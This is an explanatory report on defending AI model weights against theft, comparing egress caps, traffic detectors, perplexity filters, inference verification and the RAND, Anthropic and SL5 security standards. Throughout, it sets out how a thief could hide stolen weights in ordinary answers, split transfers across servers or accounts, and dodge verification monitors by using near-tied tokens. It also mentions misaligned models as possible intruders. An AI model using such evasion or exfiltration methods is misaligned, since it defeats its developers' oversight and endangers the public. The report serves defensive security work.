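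In the slow leak, which uses the method that Brown and colleagues describe, 200,000 accounts receive data hidden in ordinary-looking answers. At 600 MB of hidden data a day, the thief needs 375 days to steal the weights. The cap doesn't slow the leak, because it allows a thousand times as much traffic as the accounts receive. A detector that measures volume won't flag the accounts either, because they receive only 0.2% of the service's output.

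The company's best chance is to find the thief in some other way during those 375 days. If it has a 0.57% chance of doing so each day, the thief finishes 12% of the time, but at 0.1% a day, that rises to 69%. The company could also add up what each account has received over many months, but this requires old records. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of deleting logs after 90 days leaves companies unable to reconstruct long intrusions.

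Even here, the cap has some value. Suppose the thief has half of the file and sees signs that investigators are close. Without a cap, the thief could send the other half in 90 seconds over the 10 Gbit/s connection. With the cap, sending it would take at least 27 minutes, and the sudden rise in traffic would probably set off an alarm.

In the third theft, each of the 10,000 servers sends a different 22.5 MB piece of the file. If they all send at the same time, at 1 Mbit/s each, the theft takes three minutes. A server normally sends about 300 MB a day, so its daily total rises by only 7.5%, and a detector that scores each server once a day might fail to flag the theft even after it is over.

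With the cap at the chokepoint, the company still has 54 minutes to detect a theft, but it can use that time only if the detector adds the servers' traffic together and checks the total every few minutes. The device that enforces the cap already counts this total, so it could also raise an alarm when the service uses far more of its allowance than usual.

If one device does both jobs, though, an intruder who takes it over could lift the cap and silence the alarm. The formulas multiply the benefits of the cap and the detector, which assumes that the two don't fail together. Kutscher reports that espionage groups target network devices such as routers, which typically can't run the usual security software. BRICKSTORM was one of the programs they installed on these devices. This is a further argument for the independent monitors in the Redwood Research proposal.

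For the model with 10,000 selected users, a cap at twice the average traffic would be about 56 kbit/s. Under that cap, the fast copy and the parallel copy would each take 375 days, and about 15 MB would leave during the 35 minutes the company needs to respond. A thief who hid data in every answer the model normally sends would need about 20 years to copy the weights.

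## Checking that permitted outputs carry no hidden data

Neither an egress cap nor a detector that monitors network traffic can reveal stolen weights hidden in ordinary answers, so a company has to check the answers themselves.

### Filters that read the text

The simplest check searches for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief can easily evade it by turning the numbers into words.

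A perplexity filter is harder to evade. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model typically gives each token a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Weights crudely encoded as text score far higher than ordinary prose. Karvonen proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the inference servers and blocking or flagging text with high perplexity. He thought the company could tolerate many false alarms because it could let a little flagged text through. If it let through 100 MB a day, 2 TB of weights would take 20,000 days to leave.

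One commenter on the proposal objected that a thief who picks among likely words can hide data without raising the text's perplexity, and argued that the company should compress its answers instead of testing them. Text with low perplexity compresses well, and the company can then enforce a hard limit on the number of bits. Karvonen replied that the filter could be combined with compression and worked best against a thief who controls only some of the machines. He also thought that having to write natural text would limit the thief to fewer hidden bits per word, but he had no figures for this.

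### Re-running the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter test, inference verification, which checks whether the model would have generated a word rather than whether the word is plausible.

Suppose a model has written "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a 50% chance of coming next, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 20%. The software assigns "mat" the range 0 to 0.5, "sofa" 0.5 to 0.8 and "floor" 0.8 to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the next word is "sofa".

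The software calculates this seemingly random number from a seed, a starting value that determines all the later random numbers. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get "sofa" too. If a thief writes "mat" instead to encode the next bit of the stolen file, the sentence still reads well, but the word differs from the one the seed produces.

The check has five steps:

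1. The server that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers and keeps its choice secret.
3. It feeds each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, which gives the probabilities for every token in the answer.
4. Using the logged seed, it scores each token by how likely an honest run was to produce it.
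5. It flags tokens that score below a threshold, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

In step 3, the verification server predicts each word from the logged text before it. If it wrote a new answer instead, a single different word would change everything after it.

The score has to allow for small errors in the probabilities. In the example, the verifier could draw a narrow bell curve around the random number and measure how much of it falls in the range for "mat". With a standard deviation of 0.01 and a random number of 0.505, about 31% of the curve falls there, so "mat" could be an honest error. With a random number of 0.62, practically none does.

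Rinberg and colleagues ran their experiments with another common way of choosing tokens, called Gumbel-Max. It adds a random number, fixed by the seed, to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. The verifier measures the gap Δ between the highest total and the total of the token that the server actually sent, then calculates:

score = ln Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2))

Here σ is the assumed size of the errors, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. If the server sent the right token, Δ is 0 and the score is ln ½, or −0.69. With σ at 1 and a threshold of −5, a token passes if Δ is at most about 3.5. A smaller σ makes the test stricter.

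### Why honest runs differ

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. If a different order moves the boundary between "mat" and "sofa" from 0.5000 to 0.4998, a random number of 0.4999 selects "sofa" instead of "mat".

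Such changes are rare. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) re-ran answers with the same seed and found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues gave OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. About 5% of the points in the resulting texts had two possible continuations, and 0.2% had more. On their own copy of Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.2% of points had any alternative.

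A company could try to remove the variation. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that a server can stop grouping requests into batches of varying size, but it then handles far fewer requests. Engineers can also rewrite the low-level software so that batch size doesn't affect the result, but this adds a fixed overhead even to work that doesn't need consistent results.

A thief can hide data in any variation that remains. If either of two tokens would pass the check at some point in the text, the choice between them can carry one bit.

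### A proved limit on what can pass

Suppose *N* different answers to a prompt would pass the check. Choosing among them can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove that a thief's chance of getting an *n*-bit message through without a flag exceeds the chance of a blind guess by at most:

(*N* − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ

With 1,024 acceptable answers, a thief can send 10 bits. The chance of successfully sending a 30-bit message is about one in a million. The proof covers every way of hiding data in the text, including undiscovered ones. It holds even if the thief's partner outside has the same model and knows the seed.

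Inference verification is a detector, but unlike a learned anomaly detector, it limits how many bits each checked token can carry without being flagged. The company still needs a cap on how many tokens leave. It also needs a chokepoint, because the proof doesn't cover data that leaves by an unlogged route.

Rinberg and colleagues also derive tighter limits for a thief whose partner can't obtain the seed. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the limit is slightly over 0.02 bits per token, or about 20 bits in a 1,000-token answer. This assumes the thief has little time to search for answers with more choices than usual. They call the 2% model very simplified, because a thief might find prompts that produce more choices. They describe another of their limits as even stronger, but its published formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same figures, so the formula probably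 contains an error.

### Results on small models

Rinberg and colleagues tested four public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, they counted how many alternative tokens would have passed the check and converted the count into bits. They staged no thefts, so the results are upper limits on how much data any thief could hide, and a real thief would probably manage less.

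The score alone didn't work perfectly. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before any randomness. They sorted tokens into three classes:

- **Safe:** the token's score is above the threshold.
- **Suspicious:** the score is too low, but the token is among the model's top few choices. With a cutoff of eight choices, such a token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
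- **Dangerous:** the score is too low and the token is also an unlikely choice.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, from which Rinberg and colleagues estimate a 200-fold slowdown. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). The lower figure is probably right, because the graphs of the results show the rate in percent. The rate is per token, so even at 0.01%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one token wrongly classed as dangerous.

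The paper's example also has a confusing unit. It says that for a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the method extends a theft from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days without the method. The example works if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. At 0.5% of that, 5 GB of stolen data can leave each day, and 1 TB takes 200 days.

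The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who uses the text's entire capacity, about 16 bits per token. That thief would be sending gibberish, which a perplexity filter should catch. A fairer comparison is with the 5 hidden bits per word that Brown and colleagues consider the best achievable in natural text. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is 3.75 bits per token. Reducing that to 0.08 bits per token (0.5% of 16) is a slowdown of about 47-fold.

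This is still a large gain for the text service with 100 million users. The table shows how long stealing the 3.6 TB model would take after compression to 225 GB, if the 0.5% limit holds for a model of that size.

| What the thief controls | Without verification | Staying within the 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer the service sends | 17 hours | 34 days |
| Answers to 200,000 accounts | about a year | 46 years |

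Verification therefore slows even the leak to 200,000 accounts, which a cap barely affects.

### How many answers to check, and the cost

The company can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them, because the thief can't tell which ones will be checked. If the thief has tampered with 1% of answers, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one tampered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers a day, so 12,460 is 0.0025% of the daily total.

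A larger sample also makes up for false flags. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of untampered answers and catches every tampered one, a sample of 12,460 produces about 740 flags on a day with tampering and about 620 on a day without. Most of the 740 flags are false, but the total is far above its normal range. A larger sample doesn't help against a thief who uses only tokens that pass the verifier's check.

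Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is typically three to five times faster. Checking a small sample therefore adds a negligible amount of computing. To check every answer before releasing it, a company would need at least another fifth to a third of the computing it uses to write the answers, plus the computing needed to process the prompts again.

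In principle, the inference server could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly, and the machine checking the proof wouldn't need a copy of the weights. Producing the proof is far too slow at present. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a proof took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took 46 seconds.

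Verification can also find faults unrelated to theft. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Their method detected similar simulated bugs, so a company might find it worth running even if nobody tried to steal its weights.

### What the company has to trust

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief fully controls the inference server. The limit holds only if several things outside that server work as intended.

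| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| There are no side channels | The thief can send data in the timing of messages, while the text itself passes every check |
| The verification server is honest | A compromised verifier can approve every answer |
| The logs are complete and nobody can alter them unnoticed | The thief can log an honest answer and send the customer a different one |
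| Every output has a matching input | The server can send messages that nobody requested, and the verifier has no prompt from which to re-run them |
| The choice of sample is secret and random | The thief can tamper only with answers that the verifier won't check |
| The thief can't choose the seeds | The thief can try seeds until an honest answer happens to contain the right data |

The verification server needs the weights, so attackers could steal them from there too. But it is easier to protect than an inference server. It doesn't have to be fast or serve customers, and it only needs to send out its verdicts, so the company can put a very tight egress cap on it. The company could even keep it disconnected from other networks most of the time.

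Giving the verifier different chips and software makes it less likely that one flaw compromises both servers, but it also increases the honest variation between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that with Qwen3-30B-A3B, their basic score couldn't reliably detect the smallest faults when they pooled honest runs from different set-ups. It could do so from a few thousand tokens when the set-ups matched.

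The logs may be harder to secure, because they have to record what actually left the building. The check is worthless if the inference server writes its own log, but the equipment at the chokepoint could write it. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry on several independent systems, so that a thief would have to break into all of them to alter the log unnoticed.

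### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm, and that choice matters a great deal. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to sound at the first dangerous token, at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers set it off. The same rule missed every theft by a simulated attacker who didn't know the seed. That attacker used only words the model ranked highly, so the mismatches counted as suspicious, not dangerous.

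Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a monitor that adds up evidence across answers. It notes whether each answer contains a token that differs from the expected one by more than a set margin. Suppose this happens in a share *q* of honest answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 otherwise. λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers. If *q* is 10% and λ is 5, the score is multiplied by 5.5 after an answer with a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected score stays constant. If tampering causes half of all answers to contain a mismatch, the score typically reaches 200 after about ten answers.

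A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. An alarm that goes off when the score reaches 200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever going off falsely. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk of underestimating *q*, and they average seven such scores with different margins. The total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring runs, which is a much stronger guarantee than a false-positive rate per token.

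In tests on four models, the monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch, because they could restrict their changes to near-ties, where honest errors also occur. The monitor always caught this attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B produced three times as many mismatched tokens, which made the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from honest errors.

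At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controlled every answer of the text service would need about 90 days to send 225 GB. A thief with 200,000 accounts would need more than a century. A company can make the theft harder still by keeping the seed on a separate machine that chooses the tokens, so that breaking into the inference server doesn't reveal the seed.

In these tests, the monitor had only 250 answers in which to catch each theft and 125 honest answers from which to estimate *q*. A large service could use millions of both and might catch slower leaks. But the guarantee holds only while the model, hardware and mix of prompts stay the same as when the company measured *q*. After a major change, the company has to measure *q* again, at a time when it is sure that nobody is tampering with the answers.

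## What RAND, Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force prescribe

RAND's 2024 advice on protecting weights came a year before inference verification appeared and relies on simpler measures: limits on output, narrow interfaces, isolated networks and monitoring. For each security level, RAND set a benchmark listing the minimum measures a system would need to reach that level. It offered these benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

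### RAND's limits on output

The benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 put no limit on outbound data. They cover basics such as encryption, access logs and keeping weights off laptops. Limits first appear at SL3, where a major worry is an employee who copies the weights with a tool meant for ordinary work, or an intruder who uses that employee's account. Staff can work with the weights in one of three ways:

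- They can use functions that the security team has checked and found hard to abuse. A public service, for example, might accept only text and return only tokens. The check has to be strict, because someone could copy an entire model with a function that returns one weight at a time.
- They can run any code they like on a secured server that lets out very little data. RAND's example is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
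- They can work freely in a closed room, on computers with no outside connections, if security checks stop storage devices from going in or out.

A company at SL3 can therefore do without an output cap if it uses the other two methods. Any cap it does use applies to its researchers, not its customers.

At SL4 the cap is no longer optional, and RAND calls for hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to enforce it on every continuous connection between the protected set-up that holds the weights and the outside world. The cap might total 5% of the size of the weights per year, though RAND thought the threshold needed more research. Every external connection also has to pass through special-purpose chips that can't run arbitrary code and accept only simple requests, such as a prompt for the model to answer.

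At SL5 a company has two options. It can keep the weights on a completely isolated network and let at most 50 GB a month leave by any means, including discs and paper, and only after several people approve the export. Or it can keep them in a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that store and use secret keys without revealing them. The new kind would do the same for weights, running and fine-tuning the model inside the device. RAND expected companies to serve customers from such modules but knew of nobody who had built one.

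RAND also gives two more concrete versions of the SL3 cap: a server that can send out 400 KB per hour, and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. The table applies all these examples to a thief who has compressed the 3.6 TB model to 225 GB and can use the whole allowance.

| RAND's example | Data allowed per year | Time to move 225 GB |
|---|---|---|
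| SL3: 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 64 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights per year | 36 GB | 6 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 600 GB | 4.5 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights per year | 180 GB | 15 months |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 4.5 months |

(RAND equates 400 KB per hour with about 100 bits per second. It is actually about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second.)

The limits don't get steadily tighter as the security level rises. The 50 researchers' quotas add up to 17 times the 1% that RAND suggests as a total for this model, so a company can't adopt both figures. But a thief would need all 50 accounts to finish in 4.5 months, and with one account the theft would take almost 19 years. The SL5 figure includes physical media, and people review what leaves, so it is less loose than it looks next to the SL4 one. SL5 also includes every SL4 measure, so the 5% limit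 would still apply to continuous connections.

For the SL3 cap, RAND advised companies to base their limits on the effective size of the weights, not their size in memory, because weights can be compressed and because a quarter of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token, might be dangerous on their own. RAND suggested assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, which for the 3.6 TB model means 360 GB or less. If the company applies the same discount at SL4, its allowance falls to 18 GB a year, and an attacker would need more than 12 years to extract the 225 GB file. RAND also warned that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

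A popular service would struggle to stay within the SL4 limit. For the 3.6 TB model, 5% a year is about 490 MB a day, or 46 kbit/s. That is enough to send ten pages of text a day to each of 16,000 people, which is far too little for a service with 100 million users.

A company could get round this by choosing a smaller boundary, because RAND lets the protected set-up be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. If the service with 100 million users treated each of its 10,000 servers as a separate set-up, each would send 300 MB a day on average, well within the limit. But the servers' limits add up, so an intruder who controlled all 10,000 could move the 225 GB file in about an hour.

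### What RAND asks of detectors

At SL3, RAND calls for automated anomaly detection, with people reviewing a sample of the communications. The detector should look for jumps in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, unusually long or numerous connections, and more output than a human could read. It should also total the activity across each user's sessions, and across all users at a given time, to catch a theft spread over many small transfers or many fake customers. Even these totals would probably miss the slow leak to 200,000 ordinary-looking accounts.

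At SL4, the detector must match every communication to one of a small set of well-understood activities. Anything else raises an alert, and staff then either add the activity to the set or treat it as a breach. This is closer to a list of permitted behaviour than to a statistical baseline. A thief has fewer ways to avoid detection, but every new legitimate activity also raises an alert, and RAND accepted that a company might not be able to monitor all its systems this way. The monitoring logs go to a separate network over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder can't edit them afterwards.

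RAND also wants companies at SL4 to simulate thefts of their own model weights. Software inside the protected system repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, while a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for a way out. These exercises may be the best evidence a company can get that its bandwidth cap and alarms work.

Neither defence is supposed to be enough alone. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A single device that both enforces the cap and raises the alarm can hardly count as two layers.

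### Ideas are too small for a cap

RAND later extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing needed for a given level of performance. A rival who stole the latest insights could skip years of research.

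These insights can leak through what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call low-bandwidth channels, such as a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. An egress cap does little to stop this, because even at 400 KB per hour, the tightest of RAND's example limits, a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute to send. As their main remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing the knowledge so that few people and few computers hold all of it. A thief who gets only the insights still has to pay for training, so protecting the weights remains worthwhile.

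### Anthropic's preliminary cap

Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 security measures, many of which followed established good practice. The company singled out the egress controls as more unusual and, in an accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described them as experimental.

The system combines a cap on outbound traffic with a detector that can block unusual transfers. In 2025 the company probably depended more on the detector, because it had not yet lowered its limits far enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Neither the announcement nor the report gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how long a theft would take.

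Anthropic paired the cap with a rule that anyone who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. It reported that the two measures make it easier to monitor who uses the weights. It also planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses across its security controls, which matters for a cap because data that leaves by an exempt route doesn't count towards the limit. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and it saw the egress controls as a step in that direction.

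Anthropic calls these protections "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3. The name comes from its own policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, and not from RAND's scale. The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states, which makes it roughly comparable to RAND's SL3. But it excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND designed its SL3 output quotas for researchers with this kind of access. ASL-3 also excludes state hackers who specifically target the company, so whether the 2025 cap would stop them is not a fair test of it.

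Some of Anthropic's models run on other companies' infrastructure. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include access approval, audit logs and penetration testing but not egress limits, though the list may not be complete.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. If so, Anthropic would be breaking its promise to withstand such teams. The post does not test this claim, but an egress cap does offer little protection against someone who controls the building and the machines.

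### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and outside review of those reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it must "quickly and dramatically" improve in several areas, including preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. The first Risk Report under the policy, also published in February, has a section on notable security controls.

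Outsiders have examined parts of this work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that third-party audits of its initial ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions, but it didn't say whether any concerned the egress cap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on whether models could automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. That finding doesn't directly concern the cap, but it suggests that a similar review of the security controls would be worthwhile. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

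Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an incident that gives some idea of how quickly the company notices and stops intruders. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

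Nobody took any weights, and a cap on outbound data wouldn't have prevented the misuse. But detection took far longer than the response. If a thief sending out the 225 GB file went unnoticed for three weeks, only a cap below 1 Mbit/s would let the company stop the theft in time. A detector on the outbound connection might well flag a bulk transfer sooner than the company noticed a misused key.

The other incidents of 2026 drew attention to the risk that the model itself could be the intruder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The company had already paused outside tests of its models' hacking skills. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic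 Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, it resumed them with stronger sandboxes (isolated environments for running software), real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for the firms involved. These changes control what a model under test can reach, but they don't show whether Anthropic has tightened the bandwidth cap that protects its weights.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

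The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together staff from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI companies to have the option of reaching RAND's top level by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate the protections within six months of deciding to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still at version 0.1 in March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

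The adversary in the draft has resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose models have nearly automated AI research. Such a company would get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access to it. A tight cap is more realistic in that case because the model doesn't have to send responses to public customers.

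The draft calls for two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the SL5 network, which can link several buildings but has no connection to any outside network. The inner one surrounds each weight enclave, an isolated segment of the SL5 network for systems that need direct access to the weights, including those that train and run the models. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only approved, cryptographically signed software. An intruder who gets the weights out of an enclave still has to get them out of the SL5 network.

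The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* limits bandwidth at the edge of each enclave. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and places the limit under SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's original control calls for organisations to prevent data theft and test their defences, but doesn't prescribe a method. The draft adds a hardware-enforced cap on outbound traffic, which should hold even if every detector misses the theft. To detect theft, companies should also monitor their bandwidth use, compare traffic with its expected profile and look for steganography.

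The draft explicitly bases the cap on the assumption that models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this isn't true, a company needs other controls. The draft sets no number for the cap. Each company is to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Each company also decides how often to run its theft tests.

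If a company wants the theft of a 225 GB file to take at least five years, it must cap outbound data at no more than 45 GB a year, or about 123 MB a day. That is enough to send ten pages of text a day to each of about 4,000 employees, so the assumption looks sound for people reading the model's answers.

It looks weaker for automated research. The task force expects AI models to run their experiments in the wider SL5 network, outside the enclaves, so their code and instructions have to cross the boundary. One agent writing 100 tokens a second around the clock produces about 17 MB a day at 2 bytes per token, so seven agents would use nearly the whole allowance.

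The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests that companies save bandwidth by moving data-intensive systems into the enclave, combining results before sending them, and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning that stayed inside, the same allowance would support about 70 agents. The model in the enclave could also send only a broad plan for an experiment to a less capable model outside, which would carry it out.

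Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, which would be a heavy burden for training spread over several sites. The draft's treatment of physical media is also where it differs most from RAND's SL5 benchmark. RAND's limit of 50 GB a month includes physical media, and each device that leaves the isolated network can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 36 GB for the 3.6 TB model. RAND makes an exception only for weights inside a hardware security module. The task force would let a company carry a full copy of the weights between enclaves on a disk, so it relies more heavily on encryption and on the people guarding the disk.

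### How independent the proposals are

All three organisations want to combine a cap with monitoring. Their agreement is some evidence that the combination makes sense, but weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide, because they didn't reach this view independently. The SL5 Task Force took its levels from RAND, and both thanked some of the same people for their help, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Vijay Bolina, a former security chief of Google DeepMind.

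OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, also contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it, so his involvement doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted this kind of cap. The same applies to Google DeepMind.

Only the Anthropic entry in the table describes a control that a company has put into use.

| Body | Date | Type of limit | Role of detection | Status |
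|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | 2024 | Output quota for researchers who run their own code, such as 1% of the weights a year; one of three options | Automated detection of unusual traffic, with people checking a sample | Advice |
| RAND, SL4 | 2024 | Hardware limit on all continuous connections, such as 5% of the weights a year | An alert for any activity outside a small, known set | Advice |
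| RAND, SL5 | 2024 | Isolated network with at most 50 GB a month leaving, or special hardware modules | Everything required at SL4 | Advice; RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Limit on the rate of outbound traffic, with no figure given | Can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual | In use when announced; called preliminary |
| SL5 Task Force | March 2026 | Hardware limit at the edge of each weight enclave, with no figure set | Monitoring and traffic analysis in addition to the cap | Draft, version 0.1 |

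## What caps cost research and service

Under a cap of 45 GB a year, a thief would need five years to move the compressed 225 GB model, but the cap would also apply to everyone who works with the model. A transfer at 100 Mbit/s would use up the year's allowance in an hour. The sizes in the table are illustrative and are based on the 3.6 TB model.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 45 GB a year |
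|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of 10,000 test tasks, 100,000 tokens each | 2 GB | under 3 minutes | 16 days |
| A million generated images | 1.5 TB | 33 hours | 33 years |
| Internal activations for a million tokens | 2 TB | 44 hours | 44 years |
| A copy of the weights | 3.6 TB | 80 hours | 80 years |
| A checkpoint from which training can resume | 25 TB | 23 days | 560 years |

### Work that moves a lot of data

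A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training. Companies copy checkpoints to other sites to back them up, run experiments or serve customers from there. Resuming training also requires running averages for every weight, which bring the total to about 14 bytes per parameter with a common training method. A cap that lets staff copy a checkpoint over the network in a day would let a thief copy the same file in a day, so no cap can allow these transfers and still protect the weights.

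To get round this, Greenblatt suggested in the Redwood Research proposal that the company train the model in one data centre, under even stricter limits, and then physically carry the finished weights to the centre that serves customers. This would reduce the copying to a few trips per model.

Training one model across several data centres is harder to reconcile with a cap. In the usual method, each site works on different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each weight. The sites combine their gradients before taking the next step. At 2 bytes per number, the running example's gradient takes up 3.6 TB, as much as the model itself. If a step took a minute, each site would have to send 480 Gbit/s, about 40 million times the average rate that 45 GB a year allows. Engineers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, but it would be very hard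 to reduce traffic that much.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, often record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 values of 2 bytes for every token:

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 MB per token

2 MB × 1,000,000 tokens = 2 TB

The text takes up only about 2 bytes per token, so the activations are a million times larger. Exporting the activations for a million tokens, or about ten short books, would send out 56% as much data as the 3.6 TB model.

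Evaluation logs are much smaller, but a company may run many tests in a week, and tests of AI agents produce long transcripts. Limits on images and video affect customers. If each user of a text service also generates one image a day, the service's output rises about 50-fold, and the company would need to shrink everything by the same factor to return to the text-only cap. Karvonen suggests that weak models could compress images and sound before they leave and reconstruct them outside, which might also filter out hidden data.

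### What the SL5 draft offers instead

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would move systems that handle large amounts of data, including those for interpretability and fine-tuning, into the weight enclave, so that their traffic never reaches the capped boundary. The 2 TB of activations could then stay inside while the researcher takes out only a result. For example, the average activation over all million tokens takes up 2 MB, and a simple detector for one concept, with one weight for each of the 10,000 values in a single layer, takes up 20 KB.

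Running research inside the enclave saves bandwidth but slows the work. The draft bans interactive coding there, and all code has to be tested and signed before it runs. Interpretability researchers often look at a result, change a few lines and try again. If each approval took a day and a study needed 50 changes, they would spend ten working weeks waiting. The draft allows them to develop the code on a less sensitive model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished version, but a method that works on one model may need adjusting for another.

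Aggregating results also discards detail. An average over a million tokens won't show that the model did something strange on three of them unless the researcher already knew to look for it.

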